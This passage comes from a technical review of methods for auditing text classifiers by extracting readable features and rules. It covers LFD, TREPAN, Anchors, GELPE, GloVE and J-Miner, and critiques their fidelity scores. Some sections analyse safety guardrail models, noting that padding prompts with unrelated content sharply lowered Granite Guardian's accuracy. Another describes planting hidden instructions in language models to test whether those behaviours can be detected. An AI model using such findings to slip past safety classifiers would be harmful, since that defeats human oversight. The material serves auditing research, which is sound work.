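where σ converts any number into a probability. The term log(2 cosh Δ) grows with the gap in either direction, γₖ is the language model's general readiness to mention the feature, and β is its bias towards whichever text comes first. With γₖ = −2 and β = 0, the language model would mention a feature on which the texts are equal 21% of the time. A gap of 3 raises this to 73%, and the language model would then favour the right text 95% of the time. Silence about a feature therefore also counts as evidence, since it suggests a small gap. The software looks for the scores that best fit all the comparisons and drops features whose scores remain too uncertain.

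Arnaudo and colleagues tested this on 200 artificial cover letters with 16 known properties to find, such as years of experience. The method produced 21 features that together tracked all 16. GPT-5.4, given all the letters at once, also produced 21 features, but they tracked only 13 of the properties. Using GPT-5.4 this way cost $0.26, compared with $3.45 for the method.

The method did less well on real arguments. On Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The method found 29 features in 300 exchanges, such as "concrete illustrations" and "confrontational tone", and kept 16 as reliable. A classifier using these 16 picked the more persuasive of two replies 62.1% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an older set of 3,205 features, most of them individual words and style statistics. Word count alone gave the right answer 59.3% of the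 time. With 800 test pairs, each figure is uncertain by more than three points either way, so the readable features may add little to a word count.

### Whether people can apply the features

Wang, Xu and Yang recruited 194 people online to test how clear the features were for two tasks, one on sarcasm and one on science and technology news. At least three people applied each definition to the same 25 texts. People agreed with each other more on LFD's features (average kappa of 0.69 on sarcasm and 0.68 on news) than on TBM's (0.27 and 0.45). The language model's scores also matched the majority of people much better for LFD (0.99 and 0.84) than for TBM (0.26 and 0.43).

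Much of this advantage probably comes from the features that are simple text patterns, which any two programs will score identically. For five of LFD's news features that required understanding the text, the kappa between people was 0.39, slightly below TBM's average. Two language models reached 0.75 on the same five features, so their scores were more consistent with each other than people's were. By the formula above, a kappa of 0.39 allows an error rate of about 19%. Checking whether two language models agree is an inexpensive way to discard bad definitions, but an auditor still needs people to score a sample of texts for any feature that depends on meaning.

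People find subjective features hard to label, whoever writes the definitions. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), non-experts labelled evaluative language in TED talks. For one category, "Judgement", their agreement with a senior linguist's labels reached 0.50 in only one subject area, the arts. This difficulty poses the greatest risk when a classifier relies heavily on one such feature. In *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction* (2026), the most influential feature for Kickstarter projects was a language model's rating of the "specificity of core noun" in the title. It had nearly ten times the influence of the next feature, yet two readers might well rate the same title differently.

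The scores can also contain information that the feature's name does not suggest. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and defines it as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true value of the feature, Ĉ the model's score for it, Y the label, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a language model has to decide whether comments contain an insult, and says yes too readily when a comment seems hostile for some other reason. The rule "contains an insult" would then match a toxicity filter better than actual insults do. TBM's sarcasm features may have this problem, since the model's scores predicted the label fairly well but hardly matched the scores that people gave. An auditor can check for it by having people score the feature without seeing the label, then measuring the rule's fidelity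 again with their scores.

### Features that restate the label

A feature can be clear and easy to validate but explain very little about how a classifier works. One example comes from sports news, where TBM's feature "mention of athlete or sports team" achieved 97.2% on its own, almost as much as the full classifier. Wang, Xu and Yang cite "mention of sports terminology" as a typical feature that merely renames the label. Butler and colleagues present nearly the same feature, "contains sports-specific terminology", as one that a practitioner can validate.

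Wang, Xu and Yang measured the problem by calculating the correlation between each feature and the label. TBM had a feature with a correlation above 0.60 on four of the ten tasks, all about news, while LFD's highest was 0.59. They also asked 38 people to rate the features from 1 (practically the answer to the task) to 5 (independent of it), and LFD's average was higher on all ten tasks. Four of TBM's six sarcasm features, including "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony", received the lowest possible rating. None of the six had a correlation above 0.60, presumably because the language model could not score them accurately enough to track the label. A correlation test alone would have missed those four, so someone also has to read the definitions.

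LFD's design discourages restatements but doesn't rule them out. The first one can enter the list, but a second adds nothing to the predictions and so fails the selection test. An optional correlation limit would keep the first one out too, but Wang, Xu and Yang switched it off to see whether the rest of the design was enough.

In an audit of Perspective, "is rude or disrespectful" would be a restatement of this kind, because it paraphrases Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. High fidelity would show that a language model and Perspective largely agree about what is toxic, but not which words or topics raise Perspective's scores. Low fidelity would be more useful, because it would suggest that Perspective departs from Jigsaw's definition, and the auditor could read the comments on which the language model and Perspective disagree.

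### Reviewing rules as well as features

In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) had people review finished rules. Their classifier, a language model, sorts products from the online shop Flipkart into 351 categories. For each pair of categories the classifier often confuses, a language model goes through the misplaced products, writes down what points to the correct category, and condenses these notes into one rule. Adding the rules to the classifier's prompt raised its F1 from 74.2% to 76.7%.

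The three authors each reviewed the same 50 rules alongside example products and rejected any they found incorrect, misleading, incomplete or unhelpful. They accepted the rule in 131 of 150 judgments (87.3%). That is encouraging, but they were grading their own system, and the average doesn't show whether they objected to the same rules. They also judged whether each rule correctly separates two kinds of product, which a rule can do without describing how any classifier behaves.

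Reviewing a rule takes longer than labelling a text, so it has to improve the classifier more to be worthwhile. Karamanolakis, Hsu and Gravano measured this trade-off in *Interactive Machine Teaching by Labeling Rules and Instances* (2024), using a system called INTERVAL. The system selects a text that its current classifier classifies with low confidence, and an expert labels it. The system then extracts rules that would give this text the same label and that cover at least 100 texts, and the expert accepts or rejects the best one. In one example, the expert reviewed several rules for a news story about India's prime minister, labelled "World". The expert accepted the rule that "prime minister" means "World" but rejected the rule that "international" means "World", because "international" is also common in business news.

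With 100 answers, half judging rules and half labelling texts, the average F1 over six tasks was 82.8%, compared with 76.1% when all 100 answers were labels. Ten mixed answers did as well as 100 labels. On average, mixed feedback was better as long as judging a rule took no more than 5.2 times as much effort as labelling a text. This limit ranged from twice the effort for classifying questions to nine times for Yelp reviews.

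However, a program stood in for the experts and accepted a rule if it matched the true labels often enough. Real reviewers have to estimate this from a few examples, and Flock's workers were poor at judging which features mattered, so the break-even point with real reviewers is probably lower. Auditors have an advantage because the classifier under audit can label every text that a rule covers. Software can then calculate the rule's precision, so reviewers can focus on checking whether the feature fires where it should.

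### Describing the data or the classifier

The experiments with TBM, LFD and evolved rubrics all fitted features to the correct labels. These features determine the new classifier's output because they are its only input, but another classifier trained for the same task may not use them. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) similarly points out that features researchers discover in an existing model do not necessarily contribute to its decisions.

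In the credit-risk task, Haiku called about four in five applicants a risk when it labelled them directly, although only half were. Counting Haiku's answers is enough to reveal this bias, though Butler and colleagues credit the readable features with exposing it. The features, such as high revolving debt, predict which applicants are a risk and do not explain why Haiku answered as it did. To investigate that, an auditor would have to fit the features to Haiku's answers instead of the true outcomes.

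In an appendix, Arnaudo and colleagues analyse the decisions of existing models. Four language models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, judged 2,000 pairs of student essays from each of two collections. They first chose the better essay and then listed the qualities it had more of. The statistical model gives each essay a score for each quality and assumes that the first essay wins with probability σ(Σₖ Δₖ + β), where σ is the logistic function, Δₖ is the first essay's score for quality k minus the second's, and β is the position bias. Qualities whose scores vary more between essays have more influence on the verdicts. In the persuasive essays, control of the thesis had about the same influence for all four models, with a spread between 0.94 and 1.01, but the spread for sentence-level control ranged from 0.82 to 2.11. The largest position bias was 2.6, which means that if two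 essays had equal total scores, the one in the favoured position would win 93% of the time.

The fitted scores predicted the verdicts well, but this is weak evidence that they measure the named qualities, because the statistical model can give each essay whatever total best fits its wins and losses. A better test is to use the scores to predict which qualities a language model will mention in comparisons left out of the fitting. On this test, the scores reduced the squared error by only 3% to 23% compared with using each quality's average rate of mention.

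The language models also generated their explanations after the verdict, and were prompted not to count length as a quality. Arnaudo and colleagues list a preference for longer texts among the known biases of language models used as judges. If a model had this bias, its explanations would have had to cite other qualities, and the analysis could then have attributed the preference to vocabulary or organisation. To test for this bias, an auditor would have to lengthen an essay without improving it and see whether the verdict changes.

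## Summarising a classifier's decisions as rules from its outputs alone

An auditor can derive rules from a classifier's labels alone by running the classifier on many texts and training a second model, simple enough to read, to predict the labels it gives. The second model is usually a short decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to a text and ends in a label, so each path through the tree is a rule. *ReasonX* (2026) includes a code example that does this in three lines, using a tree with at most three tests per path.

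### Trees and anchors

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, used this recipe to describe small neural networks. Their algorithm, TREPAN, adds questions one at a time, wherever they could raise fidelity most. It scores each branch n of the tree as

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the share of cases that arrive at the branch and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. A branch that 40% of cases reach, with 80% fidelity, scores 0.08 and takes priority over one that 10% reach with 50% fidelity, which scores 0.05. Ordinary tree algorithms have fewer cases to learn from as the tree grows. TREPAN avoids this by generating new cases that fit the branch and having the network label them.

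On four tasks, including heart disease and congressional voting, trees with about 9 to 12 questions agreed with the networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. On one task, recognising a type of DNA sequence, the tree matched the correct labels (87.6%) slightly more often than it matched the network (85.7%), so an auditor who looked only at the tree's accuracy would have overestimated how well it described the network.

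TREPAN generates a case by drawing a value for each feature separately. Words drawn this way rarely make a sentence, so methods for text mostly use real texts or small variations on them. In *Rule induction for global explanation of trained models*, Sushil, Šuster and Daelemans (2018) fitted if-then-else rules to a neural network that sorted newsgroup messages into four topics. They first simplified the messages according to how important each feature was to the network. The rules reproduced the network's labels with an average F1 of 0.80.

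Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, object that a simple model of a complex classifier leads users to wrong conclusions, especially since they cannot tell where it holds. They propose rules for single decisions instead. For the review "This movie is not bad", which a classifier labelled positive, the rule is that a text containing "not" and "bad" is positive. To test such a rule A, the software generates variations z of the original text x. These keep the words in A and replace others with similar words of the same part of speech. A is an anchor if

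P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z) ≥ τ,

where f is the classifier and τ is 0.95 in their examples. The search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. If several anchors qualify, it prefers the one with the widest coverage.

An anchor has a clear scope, unlike a list of word scores. From word scores, a reader who sees that "not" counted towards a positive label in "not bad" might expect the same in "not good". But the anchor's 95% precision applies to artificial variations, and it could be lower on real reviews. The anchor also doesn't cover reviews without those two words. Describing a whole classifier requires combining many local rules, as GLocalX does. According to *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), GLocalX repeatedly merges rules that cover similar records and express the same conditions.

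### The price of higher fidelity

Agiollo, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *From large language models to small logic programs*, combine attribution with a decision tree. Their method, GELPE, scores every word in every text for its contribution to the label, averages the scores for each word, and keeps the K highest-scoring words for each label. It records which of these words each text contains and which pairs occur close together, then fits a tree to the classifier's labels using these features. Some attribution methods need access to the classifier's internals, but others, including LIME, only remove or replace words and measure how the output changes.

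GELPE turns the tree into an ordered list of rules. Each rule applies only if no earlier rule did, and the last rule assigns a default label. One list has 32 rules, so anyone applying the last one must first check that the other 31 don't apply. On YouTube comments, the spam rules include the word "subscribe" and its misspelling "suscribe".

The table shows how well such lists matched BERT models trained to recognise spam in YouTube comments and moral values in tweets about the 2016 US election.

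| Texts | Attribution method and K | Rules | Average conditions per rule | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube comments | LIME, 50 | 32 | 6.7 | 88.0% |
| YouTube comments | LIME, 150 | 57 | 9.4 | 94.0% |
| Election tweets | SHAP, 250 | 16 | 4.1 | 70.5% |
| Election tweets | LIME, 250 | 131 | 10.8 | 76.7% |
| Election tweets | Gradient sensitivity, 250 | 369 | 17.9 | 76.8% |

For the election tweets, the LIME list matched BERT about six points better than the SHAP list, but it had eight times as many rules, each more than twice as long. The gradient sensitivity list had nearly three times as many rules as the LIME list and matched BERT almost no better. A list of 369 rules with 18 conditions each is too long to check by reading. Longer summaries also matched more closely in a study outside text. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*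 (2026), a language model wrote formulas to imitate models that predict patient outcomes. Its formulas had a median of 128 terms and explained 97.6% of the variation in the models' outputs, while a human analyst's, with 42 terms, explained 95.9%. An auditor who wants to read the summary may reasonably prefer the shorter version.

### From one prompt to a policy

Rules made of words also become long because many words can express the same idea. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) therefore builds rules from concepts such as "culinary context". Its CLoVE algorithm explains single decisions, and its GloVE algorithm condenses those explanations into a policy.

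Their example is the prompt "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?", which a guardrail model wrongly labels harmful. CLoVE first has a separate language model, the generator, argue for each label and condense its arguments into concepts. LIME then identifies the words that pushed the guardrail model towards each label: "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless. Another language model, the verifier, judges whether these words support each concept. In symbols, the concepts that survive for text x and label y are

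C(x | y) = {c ∈ G(x, y) : V(c, L(x, y)) = 1},

where G(x, y) is the generator's list, L(x, y) is LIME's list of words, and V is the verifier's yes (1) or no (0). The resulting explanation is "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry". The DESPITE part is helpful to an auditor because it suggests an exception that the policy may lack, in this case for cooking.

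GloVE turns all these explanations into a graph. Each concept is a node, grouped by the label it supports, and arrows connect the concepts on the two sides of each explanation. The fish prompt contributes four arrows, from each of the two harmful concepts to each of the two harmless ones. GloVE then repeatedly picks a cluster of similar concepts that support the same label. Suppose one cluster contains "cutting off heads", "stabbing" and "dismemberment". A language model proposes several names for it, such as "bodily violence", and a tool called FactReasoner estimates the probability that each concept implies each name. GloVE chooses the name that the most concepts imply with probability above a threshold t, and merges those concepts under it. The new node keeps their arrows, so "bodily violence" points to "culinary context".

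After a set number of rounds, each remaining concept becomes a rule, such as "harmful if bodily violence despite culinary context". The word "despite" is misleading, because the rule fires only if the text contains bodily violence and at least one of the concepts listed after "despite". A violent request with no such context does not trigger it. Only a concept without any arrows produces a rule that fires on that concept alone. If another prompt was harmless because of its culinary context despite bodily violence, the policy also contains the reverse rule. Both rules then fire on the fish prompt, and the policy needs some way to choose between them.

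Gajcin and colleagues call the summary "provably faithful", but their proofs concern how well it preserves the local explanations. If those explanations misdescribe the guardrail model, the summary will too. The proofs also allow some loss, because their lower bound on a merged concept's probability contains the factor tᴺ after N rounds. With t = 0.9, this factor falls to 0.35 after ten rounds. The method also favours broad names, because more concepts imply a broad name than a narrow one. "Cutting off heads" and "stabbing" both imply "physical activity", but a rule about physical activity would match far too many texts.

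### What the fidelity scores mean

Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE on two guardrail models, IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's LlamaGuard, using seven collections of texts, and compared it with GELPE. Each cell in the table gives the rules' fidelity, then their F1, with the guardrail model's labels treated as the correct answers.

| Test set | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
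|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.61 / 0.75 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.97 / 0.98 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.16 |
| HarmBench | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 / 0.85 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.68 / 0.28 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 / 0.87 | 0.56 / 0.65 | 0.70 / 0.73 | 0.61 / 0.75 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
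| XSTest | 0.74 / 0.81 | 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.63 / 0.08 |

For Granite Guardian, GloVE had higher fidelity than GELPE on six collections and tied with it on BeaverTails. For LlamaGuard, GELPE had higher fidelity on five collections, though sometimes with a very low F1.

The highest scores are the least informative because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, and a working guardrail model will flag nearly all of them. The rule "always harmful" would then score close to 1.00 without describing anything about the model. On SimpleSafetyTests, GELPE scores 0.22 for Granite Guardian and 0.99 for LlamaGuard, and this difference may reflect little more than the default label at the end of its rule list.

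The opposite imbalance explains GELPE's odd result for LlamaGuard on XSTest, a collection designed to reveal exaggerated caution. From the fidelity a and the F1, one can calculate the share of texts that the rules and the classifier both flag:

share both flag = F1 × (1 − a) / (2 × (1 − F1)).

For GELPE this is 0.08 × 0.37 / (2 × 0.92), or 1.6%. The rest of the agreement, about 61% of the prompts, is on prompts that both pass. A rule that never fires would therefore score at least 0.61.

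GloVE's fidelity on XSTest is 0.60, no better than that rule's. By the same formula, GloVE and LlamaGuard both flagged 39% of the prompts. If GloVE and GELPE were tested on the same prompts, GloVE's rules flagged nearly everything LlamaGuard flagged, but also at least 60% of what it passed. Cohen's kappa would then be roughly 0.3 for GloVE and 0.05 for GELPE. GloVE's policy therefore contains information about LlamaGuard, but makes it look much stricter than it is.

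Imbalance also affects the original evaluation of GELPE. On a collection of text messages, the rules matched BERT's decisions on 86.2% to 91.8% of messages, depending on the attribution method and K. About 87% of the messages there are legitimate, so the weaker versions may have learned nothing about spam.

Gajcin and colleagues also ran GloVE without the FactReasoner check. For Granite Guardian, fidelity fell from 0.88 to 0.05 on AgentHarm and from 0.99 to 0.00 on SimpleSafetyTests. For LlamaGuard, it fell from 0.77 to 0.32 on SafeRLHF. The check evidently prevents some merges that would greatly reduce fidelity. But removing it raised fidelity from 0.93 to 1.00 on HarmBench for Granite Guardian and from 0.57 to 0.69 on XSTest for LlamaGuard.

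On OpenAIMod, the version without the check matched LlamaGuard on 73% of texts (a fidelity of 0.73) but had an F1 of zero. The rules and LlamaGuard therefore never flagged the same text, and agreed only on texts that both passed. Labelling every text harmless would give a fidelity of at least 0.73, well above the 0.56 that the full version of GloVE achieved. But the two versions' scores are hard to reconcile, because the full version's fidelity and its F1 of 0.60 imply that LlamaGuard flagged at least 33% of the texts, while the other version's scores imply at most 27%. The two versions may have been tested on different texts, or the software may have counted texts on which no rule fired one way for fidelity and another way for F1.

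The scores also vary between experiments. GloVE's fidelity to Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 0.83 in the main comparison but 0.74 in the experiment on the check. This 9-point difference is almost as large as GloVE's 12-point lead over GELPE. For readers to interpret such results, researchers would need to report the majority baseline, the full table of agreements and disagreements, and the variation over repeated runs.

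### When the summary is steadier than the classifier

Gajcin and colleagues next altered 100 texts from each of five collections and measured how much the accuracy of the guardrail models and their rules fell, judged by the correct labels. In one test, a language model added unrelated content before and after each text. On OpenAIMod, this lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 points but raised that of GloVE's rules by 4. When the language model expanded the texts instead, LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 21 points and that of its rules by 8.

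This stability is a failure in an audit, though the researchers count it in GloVE's favour. It would be an advantage if the rules were going to replace the guardrail model. Before the change, the accuracy of Granite Guardian and its rules on OpenAIMod differed by only one point. If the 100 texts were typical, the rules were about 32 points more accurate afterwards, so the two must have disagreed on at least 32% of the texts. Fidelity therefore fell from 83% to at most 68%. An auditor who relied on the rules would have missed that irrelevant padding can defeat the guardrail model, a weakness an audit should reveal.

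The rules can also fail to reflect an improvement in the classifier. Inserting punctuation raised Granite Guardian's accuracy on OpenAIMod by 19 points but lowered the rules' accuracy by 2. On XSTest, none of the seven alterations changed the measured accuracy of either guardrail model or either set of rules. This looks more like a scoring error than perfect stability.

### What connects the concepts to the classifier

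A guardrail model typically returns only a label, so Gajcin and colleagues use a separate language model, the generator, to write the concepts. The concepts therefore initially reflect what the generator associates with harmful prompts. Only LIME's word list connects them to the guardrail model, and the verifier can accept concepts that the list only loosely supports. It accepted "distressing imagery" for the fish prompt, where the only words on the harmful side were "cut off". If the guardrail model is just reacting to "cut off", it might also flag a question about cutting the crusts off a sandwich, which involves no distressing imagery.

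Gajcin and colleagues write that CLoVE verifies that its concepts are "causally sufficient to flip the outcome". The algorithm does not test this, because although LIME varies individual words, CLoVE never adds or removes a concept to see whether the label changes.

The word lists are uncertain too. Agiollo and colleagues applied seven attribution methods to the same BERT models and compared the average score each method gave each word. Most pairs of methods showed little or no correlation, even on simple spam detection. LIME and SHAP, two of the best-known methods, were uncorrelated although both alter the input. Some of the methods may be unreliable, or each may capture a different part of what BERT does. Rules built from LIME's words had the highest fidelity in most of the tests, which is some evidence for LIME, but high fidelity does not show that BERT relies on those words.

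People therefore cannot tell with confidence whether an unexpected explanation comes from a flawed model or a faulty explanation method, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out. The explanation "distressing imagery" could reflect real oversensitivity in the guardrail model, or the generator could have made it up. The same uncertainty applies to later uses of GloVE, such as *Who Sees the Risk?*, an IBM project that uses it to show how a language model's risk assessments vary with the stakeholder's perspective.

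### Choosing the concepts in advance

An alternative is to fix the list of concepts before looking at any classifier's decisions. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a study at Apple, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o list words and phrases relevant to safety in the BeaverTails collection. Merging similar entries left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". An embedding model then marked about ten concepts as present in each text. For each language model acting as a safety judge, the researchers used only the judge's labels to fit either a weighted sum of the concepts or rules of the form "unsafe if A and B, or if C".

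These summaries matched the judges' labels more than 80% of the time, but this figure also needs a baseline. The shared list makes judges easier to compare than GloVE does. If one judge's rules mention weapons and another's don't, the difference cannot be due to the generator using different words for the same idea.

Oesterling and colleagues make the strong assumption that no relevant feature makes a text safer. They therefore allow only concepts that count towards "unsafe", so adding a concept to a text can never change the predicted label from unsafe to safe. A judge that flags "cut off the heads" but passes it in a recipe would violate this assumption, and the rules cannot directly state the exception. GloVE's DESPITE clauses at least record that the cooking context mattered.

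### Testing the method on rules that someone planted

With an ordinary classifier, nobody knows the true rule, so a summary with high fidelity might still state the wrong one. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, avoids this problem by giving five language models hidden instructions that depend on scores for the topic of a question. In the simplest case, the model had to write several paragraphs if the topic was very common and one sentence otherwise. Rule-extraction methods then received the topic scores and measurements of the answers, such as length and subjectivity, and had to recover the conditions. These models write explanations instead of assigning labels, but the extraction problem is much the same.

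Decision trees produced between 648 and 1,058 rules per model but never recovered a planted condition exactly. RuleFit, an established method that extracts rules from many trees and keeps the most predictive ones, ranked the exact condition first in 31% of cases on average. Sovrano's own method, RuleSHAP, which prioritises features with high attribution scores, did so in 57% of cases. RuleSHAP did worst, at 40%, on the planted instructions that included a condition with gaps, such as a score of 1, 3 or 5 but not 2 or 4.

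Sovrano also used the Matthews correlation coefficient to measure how well the top-ranked rules picked out the cases that met the planted condition. This is the correlation between two yes-or-no labels, and it remains informative when one label is rare. RuleSHAP scored 0.76 and RuleFit 0.75, but RuleSHAP stated the actual condition nearly twice as often. Part of this difference may come from equivalent rules worded differently, since the exact test doesn't count those as matches.

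Sovrano left GloVE out of the comparison because its code was not available. An auditor could run a similar test on GloVE using a guardrail model that takes its policy from the prompt. The auditor would add a known rule to the prompt, such as a ban on questions about fish, and check whether the policy GloVE extracts includes that rule.

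## Rules taken from a classifier's internal activity, and classifiers built on named features

GloVE had to get its concepts from a separate language model because a guardrail model's labels contain none. An auditor with a copy of the classifier can instead look for candidate features in the numbers the classifier computes to produce a label. Developers can go further and build a classifier that must compute its labels from features with readable names.

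### Reading a hidden state

Many text classifiers are language models further trained on labelled texts. A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Each layer updates these hidden states. After the last layer, the model converts a hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores determine the next token when the model generates text, but classification uses only the scores of the label tokens, such as "1" for toxic and "0" for not toxic.

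A vocabulary readout makes this conversion early, on a hidden state from a middle layer, to see which words score highest there. Gao and colleagues use a version called the Jacobian lens, or J-Lens, in J-Miner:

r = U · Norm(J h),

where h is the hidden state, J is a matrix that estimates how changes at that layer carry through to the last one, Norm is the model's own rescaling step, and U converts the result into vocabulary scores. They estimated J from 1,000 passages of Wikipedia. An older readout, the logit lens, leaves out J.

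A sparse autoencoder doesn't use the vocabulary. It is a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a very large set:

a = σ(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d a + b_d,

where a lists how active each feature is, σ is a simple function that typically sets negative values to zero, and ĥ is the reconstructed hidden state. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features inactive. This helps because a single number in a hidden state often responds to several unrelated things, while a sparse feature tends to respond to one. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen Team released sparse autoencoders for seven of its language models. The smallest of these models has 2,048 numbers in each hidden state, and its autoencoders have about 32,000 features, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at once.

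These features have no names at first. Researchers usually show a language model some texts on which a feature is active and ask what the texts have in common, so the name is a guess based on examples. A vocabulary readout gives a word immediately, but that word can mislead too.

### From word-named events to a rule

J-Miner starts from a trained classifier, which in most experiments is a small Qwen model with 24 layers. It records the three highest-scoring vocabulary entries at every token of the text in each of the top ten layers. It discards words from the prompt and words that name the task or its labels, such as "toxic". The remaining words form a set E(x) for each text x, and each word v gives a yes-or-no variable that "fires" when v is in E(x).

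J-Miner then ranks the variables by how differently they fire for the classifier's two labels:

Δ(v) = |P(v fires | f(x) = 1) − P(v fires | f(x) = 0)|,

where f is the classifier. It ignores variables that fire on fewer than 3% of texts. If "hate" fires on 70% of the comments labelled toxic and 10% of the others, Δ is 0.6. The rule "toxic if 'hate' fires" then reproduces 70% of the toxic labels and 90% of the others, an average of 80%. In general, the best rule with one variable has an average of (1 + Δ) / 2 over the two labels.

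The software keeps the K variables with the highest Δ and fits a scorecard to the classifier's own predictions:

z = b + w₁c₁ + … + w_K c_K, with label 1 if z > 0,

where cⱼ is 1 if variable j fires and 0 if not. Logistic regression supplies the weights wⱼ and the constant b. On toxicity, b is negative, so a comment counts as harmless unless enough variables such as "hate" and "absolutely" fire. Alternatively, J-Miner searches for the best Boolean rule, which joins up to five conditions with "and" and "or". A condition such as "not bad" means only that "bad" did not appear in the readouts. It does not mean that the text is good.

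The table gives fidelity for six classifiers. The last column shows how often a variable's name appears in the text when that variable fires.

| Classifier | Majority baseline | 16 literal words | 1 variable | 16 variables | Boolean rule | Firings with the word in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam texts | 50.0% | 92.3% | 95.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 5.8% |
| Formal style | 51.5% | 78.7% | 83.3% | 95.3% | 94.0% | 27.0% |
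| Toxic comments | 57.2% | 61.0% | 77.8% | 90.5% | 89.5% | 1.5% |
| Film reviews | 52.2% | 69.8% | 76.0% | 89.5% | 83.3% | 6.6% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 56.2% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 4.1% |
| Sarcastic headlines | 54.8% | 66.3% | 58.3% | 75.0% | 69.3% | 13.5% |
| Mean | 53.7% | 71.7% | 76.7% | 88.8% | 86.0% | 9.8% |

The gain over literal words is largest for the toxicity classifier, where a rule with two variables matches the classifier on 86.0% of comments. GELPE's much longer rule lists for election tweets matched BERT less closely. The tasks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that rules can be much shorter when their features come from inside the classifier. For sarcasm, even 64 variables match only 82.8% of the classifier's decisions.

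These rules describe the classifier's own peculiarities less well than their fidelity suggests. Gao and colleagues kept the same 16 variables but fitted the weights to the correct labels instead of the classifier's predictions. The resulting scorecards matched the classifiers on 88.7% of texts, almost the same as the original scorecards. On the texts the classifiers got wrong, the refitted scorecards reproduced 63.7% of the classifiers' decisions, compared with 66.2% for the originals. The weights therefore mostly reflect what the classifiers and the correct labels have in common, though the choice of variables may still reflect the classifiers' peculiarities.

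### What a variable called "hate" means

On toxicity, a variable's name appears in the comment in only 1.5% of firings. When Gao and colleagues counted only those firings, fidelity fell to 45.8%, well below the majority baseline, while counting only the other firings gave 90.7%. In one comment, the variable "hate" fired at the words "dark" and "shameless". In the tweet "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", "amazing" fired at "soooo".

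In the rule "toxic if 'hate' fires", "'hate' fires" means that the word "hate" scored highly when J-Lens converted one of the classifier's hidden states. A reviewer will naturally take it to mean that the comment says "hate", or at least expresses hatred. A moderator can't check whether "hate" fired by reading the comment, because that depends on the classifier's internal state.

High fidelity does not show that the variables' names are accurate either. With the logit lens instead of J-Lens, the toxicity rule matched the classifier slightly more often (91.8%), although only three of its 16 variables were complete English words. Across four tasks, the variables selected with the logit lens included 29 pieces of Arabic, Chinese and other scripts and 11 fragments such as "erci" and "pekt". A toxicity rule built on sparse autoencoder features, which had no names, matched the classifier 93.3%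 of the time. All of these variables carry information about the classifier's decision, but those named by J-Lens look more like reasons for it.

Some of the information is located at punctuation rather than at words. When Gao and colleagues ignored readouts at sentence-ending punctuation, fidelity on toxicity fell from 90.5% to 85.3%. One plausible explanation is that the classifier's hidden state at a full stop summarises the sentence before it.

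The variables might also restate the label. The prompt identifies the model as a toxicity classifier before presenting the comment, so a high score for "hate" could reflect an early decision that the comment is toxic. But 16 variables from the earliest of the ten layers alone matched the classifier on 89.0% of comments, while a label read directly from that layer at the end of the prompt, where the classifier will give its answer, matched its final decision on only 55.8%. The variables are therefore not copies of a finished answer, though they could still be judgments about the toxicity of single words or phrases, which the classifier later adds up.

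### Deleting the words behind a variable

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the words at which a variable fires matter to the classifier. For each text, they took the variable that contributed most to the scorecard and predicted whether deleting the words at which it fired would raise or lower the gap between the classifier's scores for the two labels. They then deleted those words and compared the result with deleting the same number of random words from the same text.

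Deleting "dark" and "shameless" from the comment containing them moved the gap from +7.00 to −6.13, changing the label from toxic to not toxic. Deleting "won" and "best" instead left the label unchanged. Averaged over the six tasks, targeted deletions moved the gap in the predicted direction 12.45 percentage points more often than random ones. The advantage was largest on toxicity, at 21 points, and smallest on sarcasm, at 7.

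This is better evidence of reliance than fidelity is, because it measures how the classifier responds when the input changes. But on toxicity, the prediction was right for only 59% of targeted deletions, compared with 38% of random ones. Only 219 of the 600 test comments met the conditions for the test, which included having at least one active variable and losing fewer than half their words. A prediction counted as right if the deletion moved the scores in the right direction, even if the label stayed the same.

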